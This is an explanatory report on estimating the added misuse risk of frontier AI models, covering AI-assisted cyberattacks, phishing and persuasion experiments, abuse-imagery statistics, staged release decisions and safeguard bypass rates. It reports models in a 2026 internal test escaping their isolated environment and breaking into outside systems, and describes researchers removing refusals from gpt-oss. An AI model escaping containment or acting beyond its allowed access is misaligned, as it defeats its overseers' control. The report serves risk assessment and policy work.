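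Defenders have since used AI in this way. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave major software firms early access to Mythos Preview. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, according to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026). AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the organisation's engineers spent two weeks using models to look for weaknesses in their own cloud systems.

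One argument is that agents differ from earlier tools because they can carry out much of an attack, not just find a weakness for a skilled person to exploit. This changes which attacks are worth making. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of earning $3,000, so the expected income is $300. Ten hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour would cost $600, so the attack would lose money on average. An agent with the same success rate that cost $85 per attack would make a profit on average, and its owner could run hundreds of copies. The number of attacks might then grow far more than one would expect from the improvement in success rates.

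*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, adds that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for every system they protect, while attackers can spend their money on one promising target. The prices AISI found weaken this argument somewhat, because a defender can now check many systems for the former cost of one. But attackers pay the same low prices, and a company that can afford to find all the flaws in its systems may still lack the staff to fix them.

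In reaching their judgement, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not sharply favour attackers. Defenders still have better access, but only for a matter of months. Z.ai's next model was even better at finding and exploiting flaws, and the company delayed publishing the weights by just two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The second assumption looks doubtful. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks the balance currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

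The answer probably differs between targets. A browser maker that can use AI to find a flaw and update nearly all its users within days may well become safer. A small clinic with an old server and nobody to maintain it gains almost nothing from those audits. RAND's retest suggests that attacking it no longer takes much skill.

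## Sexual imagery, fraud and persuasion

People faked sexual pictures, sent fraudulent emails and argued for political candidates long before AI models could help. A model's ability to do these things is therefore weak evidence of marginal risk. Assessors need to know how far the model changes the number of incidents, the cost of each one, the quality of the result and the choice of victims. These can change separately. For example, a model might leave the number of fake sexual pictures the same but shift the victims from celebrities to schoolchildren, whom nobody with editing skills had targeted.

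Because these harms are common, researchers can observe thousands of attempts instead of guessing how likely one is. It is harder to work out which incidents would have happened without AI.

### Sexual imagery

Face-swapping programs that spread from late 2017 automated work that had required skill with Photoshop, but early versions typically needed many pictures of the victim and hours of computing. Current "nudifying" tools take very little effort to use, so most of the added risk probably comes from people who could never edit pictures themselves and who now target new victims.

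The most detailed public figures on child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 449,298 images of child sexual abuse, of which 4,586 were realistic AI-generated images, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. They found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in total, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The charity's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the increase in reports containing such material as 154%.

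For comparison, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* lists a total of 63,682 criminal videos, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 312,030 confirmed reports.

| Unit | AI-generated, 2024 | AI-generated, 2025 | Share of the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | 0.16% |
| Still images | About 7,000 (inferred from the 14% rise) | 4,586 | 1.0% |
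| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 5.4% |

AI material more than doubled, fell by a third or grew more than 260-fold, depending on the unit counted. The videos are the clearest sign of a change, because there were almost none the year before. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reports that 65% of AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. AI may let offenders make material they could not otherwise obtain, or the offenders who use it may want more extreme material.

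The figures can't show how much abuse imagery would exist without AI. Someone who generates a picture might otherwise have looked for an existing photograph, edited one, or done neither. Total confirmed reports rose by 20,300 in 2025, while reports of AI material rose by only 298, so identified AI material accounts for about 1.5% of the increase. But the analysts count only what they find, so they miss pictures that offenders make and keep private.

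AI images have also become harder for analysts to recognise. Until 2025 analysts could often rely on an overly polished look, but many AI images are now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. If 1% of the images they counted as photographs were AI-generated, the true number of AI images would be almost double the published number.

The number of pictures is also a poor measure of the number of victims. One offender can generate hundreds of pictures of the same child, while a single fake used for blackmail can do great harm. The Internet Watch Foundation has found new AI images of known abuse victims, and subscription sites offering AI models based on such children. To estimate marginal risk, researchers would want to know how many children appear in AI material, how many had never appeared in abuse imagery before, and what the offenders did with the pictures. Public counts don't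 include this information.

### Testing when the output is illegal

A developer can't test an image model by asking it for child abuse material, because making the image may be a crime whatever the purpose. Generating fake intimate pictures of a real adult as a test is also a problem because it could harm that person. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cited generating such pictures as an example of a realistic test that may be unethical, and suggested testing related lawful capabilities instead.

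A developer could check, for instance, whether a model can produce nude pictures of fictional adults. If it can't, even after a serious attempt to elicit them, it is unlikely to produce illegal sexual images. If it can, it may or may not be able to produce illegal ones, and the same uncertainty arises whenever a simpler task stands in for a harmful one. Testing with lawful requests also can't show whether the safeguards would stop an illegal one. Developers can disconnect the image generator and check whether a filter catches the wording of an illegal request, but they still won't know what the model would have produced if the filter had missed it.

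In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create legal defences for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The government said in a policy paper on the legislation that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or verify that their fixes worked. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government later widened the planned defence to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as a minister explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025).

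The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not itself permit testing. Ministers must first make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorise each tester. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet. A separate offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child abuse images was not in force when the government's legislation site last updated the text in August.

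Even with regulations in place, developers would not have to test their models. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that no law requires companies to test models for this before release or to share the results. Authorised tests would measure only what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so an assessor would still have to compare the model with image generators that people can already download.

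### Phishing

Fraud is easier to study, because researchers can send people a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email and count the clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups:

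- The control group received a generic message based on ordinary spam, and 12% clicked the link.
- A second group received an email by human experts, offering research work, and 54% clicked.
- For a third group, an AI system searched the web for each person and wrote a personal email without human help. Again, 54% clicked.
- The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but a person could correct them first. The click rate was 56%.

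The AI emails clearly beat the generic one. The evidence that they matched the experts' emails is weaker, because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% interval for the difference between AI and expert emails runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the AI's.

Some features of the experiment probably raised the click rates. Participants were expecting emails from the study, and they had told the researchers their university and field, which helped the AI system find the right person. But only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up, so some may never have seen their email.

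The experiment appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The participants and click rates are the same, so this is not a second confirmation. The closest thing to a replication is a field experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with only people's email addresses and used them to find personal information. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, reports that personalised emails raised link clicks by a factor of 2.4.

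That is well below the 4.5-fold difference in the first experiment. But the first experiment had so few people in each group that its result was compatible with anything from about a 1.5-fold to a 14-fold difference, so the two results don't conflict. The larger study is the better guide to what an attacker could expect from strangers.

Both ratios depend heavily on the generic message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes one in which 7,225 students each received one of eight emails. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% clicked on a message threatening their course registration. A good choice of topic raised clicks to 2.8 times the average, a slightly larger increase than AI personalisation produced in the field experiment. A study that compares AI with an unpersuasive generic email may attribute to AI an improvement that a fraudster could get by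 choosing a better topic.

Some studies ask people how suspicious a message looks, or what they would do with it, instead of sending them emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) uses this method to study which personal details make a message convincing, and it distinguishes these judgements from behaviour in the field. People looking for a trick in a survey may well notice one they would miss when busy. Clicks are better evidence, although a person can click without losing anything. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails sent to roughly 9,000 university employees, and also questioned 34 employees who had entered data after clicking.

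### When a cheaper message matters more than a better one

If AI-written emails only match an expert's, the model gives no uplift per message over an expert, but it can still add a lot of risk by making each message cheaper. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write one email by hand, while their AI system did both for about four cents.

They estimated how this would change a fraudster's income, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud and that each one brings in $136. The profits below are what remains after subtracting costs and the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which represents what the fraudster could earn elsewhere.

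| Email | Click rate | Human time per email | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Human expert | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $94.80 |
| AI with human checks | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $36.50 |

Each click is worth 0.0235 × $136 = $3.20 on average. Even if every recipient clicked, an expert writing two emails an hour would bring in $6.40, less than a dollar above the wage. Keeping the click rate at 54% and cutting the time per email to a minute raises the profit to nearly $95. Human checks reduce the profit because the small gain in clicks doesn't make up for the extra minutes.

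The comparison is somewhat unfair to the expert, because the calculation counts half an hour of work for each recipient even though everyone in the expert group received the same email. If we spread the half hour over 24 people, the expert earns about $77 an hour, not far below the AI. The AI's advantage is therefore greatest when the targets have little in common and each needs a different message. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building the AI system would cost about $16,000, so a fraudster would have to target roughly 10,000 people to break even.

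The 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing. The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, the step that could limit the added risk in the earlier invoice-fraud example. Defenders can also use AI to filter the emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But a sample of 18 is small enough that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter useless in an office.

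Refusals are unlikely to reduce the harm much, because the researchers easily got around them and a well-written phishing email may differ from an honest one only in the sender's intention. Limits on bulk sending or better payment checks could help without requiring the model to guess that intention.

### Persuading one reader and reaching many

Political persuasion is mostly lawful, so it counts as misuse only when someone uses a model to deceive or manipulate people. Researchers can test a model's ability to persuade directly by measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation with it.

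The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in three experiments, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about three percentage points further than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% larger effect. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points overall, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

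Personalisation, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. Prompting and further training mattered more, and they tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Since anyone can train an open-weight model further, restricting only the largest models would leave much of this risk in place.

These experiments mostly compared AI with other AI or with no persuasion. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about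 ten points.

All these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas most voters would ignore one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation changes the minds of 5% of the people who finish it, but only one in 500 of the people contacted does so. The campaign then persuades 0.01% of the people it contacts. A leaflet that persuades 0.1% of recipients would do ten times as well, even with a far weaker argument.

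In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for the cost of getting people's attention. Their experiments with 10,417 people found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. With the cost of exposure included, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. They also judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand. On this evidence, the marginal risk from a campaign that has to recruit its own audience is modest. The risk could be greater if someone influenced the answers of a chatbot that millions of voters already use, because they would not need to recruit an audience.

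### Evidence for common harms and for rare disasters

Screening tests can rule out some dangers in biology, but they are almost useless for fraud because any recent model can write a convincing email. The added harm depends on how many emails criminals send and how many succeed.

Small effects also matter more when a harm is common, and researchers can sometimes measure them. Detecting a rise in click rate from 2% to 2.4% with 80% power would take about 16,600 people per group. A study that size is feasible by email but not in a biology laboratory. The upper end of the plausible range matters most for a rare disaster, but a reliable central estimate is more useful for fraud, because a small error multiplied by millions of attempts can justify the wrong safeguard.

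Records of past harm are also more informative about common crimes than about epidemics. If fraud losses stayed flat in a year when criminals had good models, that would be evidence against an increase in risk, though better defences might have offset one. The comparison requires record keepers to use the same definitions each year and to note how criminals used AI. Phishing researchers would also need to track what happens after the victim clicks, which Heiding and colleagues left for future work.

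## Decisions before training, before internal use and at release

A developer that tests a model only once, just before release, can miss harm that happens earlier or later. A thief could copy the weights during training, or an employee could misuse a version that is never released to the public. A model that passed its tests in March could gain a web browser and further training by June, so the March results would no longer describe it. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

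Developers therefore have to decide several times whether to go ahead. They generally have more evidence each time, but less chance of undoing a mistake.

| Decision | What the developer knows by then | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | A forecast based on comparison models | Everything, since no model exists yet |
| Continue training | Test scores of unfinished versions | It can stop, retrain or delete the model |
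| Store the weights | How its security stood up to practice attacks | Nothing, once a thief has a copy |
| Let staff use the model | Test results for the finished model | It can withdraw access, but not the answers people already have |
| Release to selected users | What staff use and attempts to break the safeguards revealed | The same, with more people involved |
| Release to the public | How selected users fared | The same, but others may already have trained models on its answers |
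| Publish the weights | All of the above, and tests of altered versions | Nothing, once people have downloaded them |

### Forecasts and tests during training

Before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to forecast. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised starting with comparison models and finding out how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards work. It is worth including weaker models, because if one already poses a certain risk, the planned model probably will too. The amount of data and computing power also gives a rough idea of a model's general performance, but it predicts particular abilities poorly. The institute suggested comparing earlier forecasts with what the models did, to learn how far to trust new forecasts.

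A forecast is most useful for preparing safeguards in time. Suppose training takes four months and the safeguards for a dangerous model take six months to build. If the developer starts building them when training begins, a worrying test result at the end of training delays release by two months. Waiting for the result before starting would delay release by six months, and the developer would be much more tempted to release the model without the safeguards.

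During training, the developer can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. A low score is reassuring only about the copy tested, so a developer that tests once a month could have a dangerous model for almost a month without knowing it. The institute recommended testing more often when the forecast is uncertain, and possibly letting experts experiment with checkpoints to look for dangers that nobody predicted.

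These tests matter more now that some rules apply before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It can't meet this requirement if it discovers the danger only when training ends. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, have a Critical rating for cyberattack.

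OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how much risk there is, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

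Two incidents at OpenAI partly explain the urgency. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that models in an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. In September, a configuration error let a model in training send a question to an external chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

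The incidents show that a model can cause harm outside the company before any release review, and that isolation had failed. They are not evidence of misuse risk, because nobody was misusing these models, but someone inside the company who wanted to misuse an unfinished model could exploit the same gaps. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

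### Theft and staff use

Safeguards do little against someone who steals the weights, so the relevant estimate for theft is the uplift measured with them turned off.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to consider who would want to steal the model, to hire people to try to break in, and to plan for dishonest employees. Protections include limiting who can reach the weights, requiring two people to act together, and watching for large transfers of data. If a model is safe only while it stays secret, the institute wanted developers to build it only once the risk of theft was under control, and to change or halt the work if that risk rose.

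The marginal risk of theft also depends on what a thief could download instead. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available to download. This exemption makes sense for a model that is worse in every respect, but it would be harder to justify for one that is weaker in general but unusually good at biology.

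OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and EconoTimes reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave as intended. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own training and on filters against cyberattack and biological misuse, set up the same way as for the public, according to 日本時事新聞.

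A good result at one stage may be weak evidence of safety at the next. A model that is harmless in an isolated environment could be dangerous with access to source code, and a filter that works for customers gives no protection during internal use if it isn't running there.

The lapse at Anthropic mentioned earlier is an example. The company first released models with its biological-weapons filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on 133 million chats involving contractors, The Next Web reported. Testing the public product would not have revealed this, because its filters were on.

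Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July. The report also describes Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use both models heavily for coding and other work, and that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks. If Anthropic assessed only the models it released, it would not have to assess Model 2.

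Outsiders still depend on the company to choose what goes into the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the company's report moderately encouraging overall, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

### From a test result to a decision

Developers often set thresholds in advance and match safeguards to them, so that a test result leads to a definite action. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists what the company did after concluding that the model had probably crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training to make known weapons. It

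- strengthened the filters that block dangerous requests,
- controlled who could get an exemption from them,
- paid outsiders to report ways around them and gathered intelligence on attackers, and
- protected the weights against theft.

With these safeguards, Anthropic considered the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

A yes-or-no threshold is easy to check but treats two nearly identical models very differently if they fall on either side of it. According to *Section 2*, another summary of the same system card, Anthropic's 2026 policy gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk, partly to rely less on such thresholds. An overall assessment can take more evidence into account, but it also gives the company more room to reach the answer it wants, because outsiders can't point to a threshold that the model crossed.

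Under either method, the developer has to estimate how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. That estimate depends heavily on who makes the attempts that get through, as well as on the share of attempts the safeguards stop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year each make one attempt to get a model's help with a serious attack. For 950 of them, who are only casually interested, the model's full help would raise the chance of carrying out the attack by 1 in 10,000. For the other 50, who are determined and skilled, it would raise the chance by 2 in 100. Without safeguards, the model adds

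950 × 0.0001 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.095 attacks a year.

Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts let 100 people through. The remaining risk depends on how many of those 100 are determined:

| Safeguards | Casual people who get through | Determined people who get through | Added attacks a year | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 1.095 | None |
| Stop 90% of both groups | 95 | 5 | 0.11 | 90% |
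| Stop 90% overall, but only half of the determined | 75 | 25 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Stop 90% overall, but none of the determined | 50 | 50 | 1.005 | 8% |

In each of the last three rows, a developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop 90% of attempts, but in the last row the safeguards mostly stop people who were unlikely to succeed anyway.

Determined people will probably get past the safeguards more often, if only because they keep trying. A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes a 96% chance of at least one success over 30 independent attempts. Closing an account after a few blocked requests would help, unless the person can easily open another. The overall share is therefore a less useful measure than the success rate of a red team (people hired to defeat the safeguards) with roughly the same skill, time and persistence as the attacker in the threat profile.

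Theft adds to these figures. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them for the whole year, the expected addition is 0.05 × 1.095 = 0.055 attacks. In the second row, that would increase the remaining risk by half, even with no change to the public product.

### The margin of safety

Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.2 added attacks a year. If its red team finds that the safeguards stop 90% of each group, the measured risk, excluding theft, is 0.11 added attacks a year, which is within the limit. But the red team could try only the methods it knew about.

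The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect in the real world. The margin allows for what attackers learn after release, and the institute advised making it larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

If the developer expects three times as many people to get past the safeguards after release as the tests suggest, the expected risk is 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 attacks a year, which is over the limit. To stay within the limit, the safeguards would have to stop about 94% of both groups in the test. The factor of three is a guess, though the developer could check it against how quickly people learned to get around the safeguards on earlier models.

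When the expected risk is too high, the institute can add safeguards, take more time to improve the estimate, restrict the release further or delay it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has delayed some models that did not yet meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

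### Limited and general release

A developer can first release a model to a small group and expand access gradually. Security professionals might use the model to fix flaws before attackers can use it to find them. While the developer can still withdraw access from everyone, it also learns what the model does in real work, how often its filters block legitimate requests, and which problems the tests missed.

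A limited release provides much less evidence about misuse, because the developer chooses users for their good intentions. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would seriously try to misuse a model. Even if the developer picked 1,000 users at random, there would be a 90% chance that none of them would try. The developer would therefore expect a clean record among vetted users whether or not the model is safe to release widely.

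Developers keep some models restricted or release different versions to different users. OpenAI offers its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to vetted users through its Daybreak and Rosalind programmes. Anthropic has separate versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as described earlier. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its filters did not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they did. In the restricted areas, Fable 5 therefore offers little more than Opus 4.8 to someone who can't get past the filters, but something close to Mythos 5 to someone who can. The marginal risk again depends mostly on who gets past them.

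Before a general release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts that monitors raised while staff were using the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes using pre-release tests to decide whether to release a model, set the conditions of release, and design the other safeguards.

General release is only partly reversible. The developer can still watch for misuse, strengthen filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can't recover the answers people already have. Competitors may also have trained their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation, which could put some of the model's abilities beyond the developer's control.

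### Publishing the weights: the gpt-oss study

Because nobody can recall published weights, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers first offer a model through their own servers to see how people use it. But the results could be misleading if they depend on safeguards that downloaders can remove.

OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explained that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would alter it first. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop it refusing and make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattack.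 They did not release the altered versions.

On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the altered one beat human experts. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have concluded that the model was no help.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that mattered for the release. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's High level, and the second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The researchers assumed that the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

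For the first question, the researchers compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. For the second, they used the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Comparison | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, four internal biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
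| o3, four biology tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average |
| o3, cyberattack tests | Worse |
| Open-weight models, four internal biology tests | Generally the best, but clearly ahead of all three on only one test |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better on average |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

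The comparison with open models was deliberately uneven. The researchers altered gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. That error favours caution, but it also makes the 3 to 5 points an unreliable estimate of the model's contribution.

The comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring. Because o3 had already matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems, a model about as good could still be useful to an attacker. Customers also used o3 behind safeguards that OpenAI could strengthen at any time. The researchers chose a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers might get by defeating those safeguards, but downloading a model is much easier than repeatedly getting past safeguards. None of the tests measured how much either model helped a person.

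The study also provides some evidence about removing data before training. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Removing the data had apparently not made gpt-oss much weaker in this area, though a more thorough reduction might have.

A broader objection is that the study describes conditions in August 2025, while the weights will remain available indefinitely. The baseline changed even during the study, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests. Stronger open-weight models have since been released, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and gpt-oss now adds little or nothing for an attacker who can run them.

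But new tools can also make a model more dangerous after its weights are published. Better software greatly improved GPT-5's results in the university-network study described earlier. Similar improvements could let people do more with gpt-oss than the researchers could in 2025, and OpenAI would have no way to respond. Altering the model before testing it provided a margin of safety against the methods of that time. The safety margin for publishing weights also has to cover methods that don't exist yet, so it should be larger than the margin for a model the developer can withdraw.

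### Legal duties across the model's life

Rules in California and the EU now cover more than a model's release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The EU code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding.

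| Point | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, such as an amount of computing power | A published framework must describe the developer's thresholds and safeguards |
| Protecting the weights | Security throughout the model's life, with the exemption described above | The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights |
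| Staff use | Wider access can trigger another test | The developer must assess catastrophic risk from internal use and regularly send the state summaries |
| Release | A full risk assessment beforehand and a report to the EU's AI Office | A public report no later than release, with a summary of the risk assessments |
| Later changes | Updated reports when the risk may have changed materially | A review of the framework at least once a year |

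The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and ways around its safeguards. Companies that sign therefore commit to much of what the U.S. AI Safety Institute only suggested. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new connections to other software raise the risk.

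*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The weakness is that a company can comply even if its own framework is lenient, as long as it is honest about it. The Carnegie report says that California still needs to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

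California's SB 53 also contains a baseline. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to argue that its model's answer adds no catastrophic risk under the law.

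## Watching for misuse after release and revising the estimate

A developer's estimate at release describes one version of a model, its tools and safeguards, and the alternatives attackers have at the time. Much of that can change within months. Users share better ways to prompt the model. Someone connects it to software that lets it run programs and retry after failures, which changed the result in RAND's retest. A method of defeating the filters spreads online, or the developer blocks one. Other developers release models, and defenders repair their systems.

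These changes can affect marginal and total risk differently. Suppose an attack causes 10 expected deaths a year without the model and 14 with it, so the model adds 4. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally useful model, the figure without the first model also rises to 14. The first model's marginal risk falls to zero, but expected deaths stay at 14. If better defences instead halve the original figures to 5 and 7, the marginal risk falls to 2 and people are safer.

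### What should trigger a new assessment

Nobody has settled how often to re-evaluate a released model or what should prompt a re-evaluation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) lists these among many open questions that CAISI gathered from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The report covers every kind of monitoring, from reliability to misuse, and mainly describes problems rather than recommending solutions.

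An old model still needs to be re-evaluated for misuse while people can use it, even if more powerful models are in use, because its safeguards may be weaker, as they were on the Claude models that the bird flu researcher used.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to update their estimates when they learn more about real-world impact, or when wider changes make society more or less vulnerable. In practice, a developer could reassess after any of these events:

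| Event | What it may change | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A way round the safeguards becomes public | Residual risk | Whether it works, and how many accounts use it |
| The developer retrains the model or changes its filters | Abilities and safeguards | Test results for the version now in use |
| The model gains a browser, other tools or better agent software | Abilities | The screening tests, with the new tools |
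| A rival releases, restricts or withdraws a similar model | The baseline | What attackers would now use instead |
| Defenders close a route to harm, or a control on materials lapses | Risk with and without the model | The affected steps in the threat profile |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | Assumptions about attackers | Whether the threat profile included this route |
| Monitors find much more or less misuse than expected | The forecast itself | The number of attempts, and the share that succeed |
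| Six months pass without any of the above | Many small things | The whole estimate |

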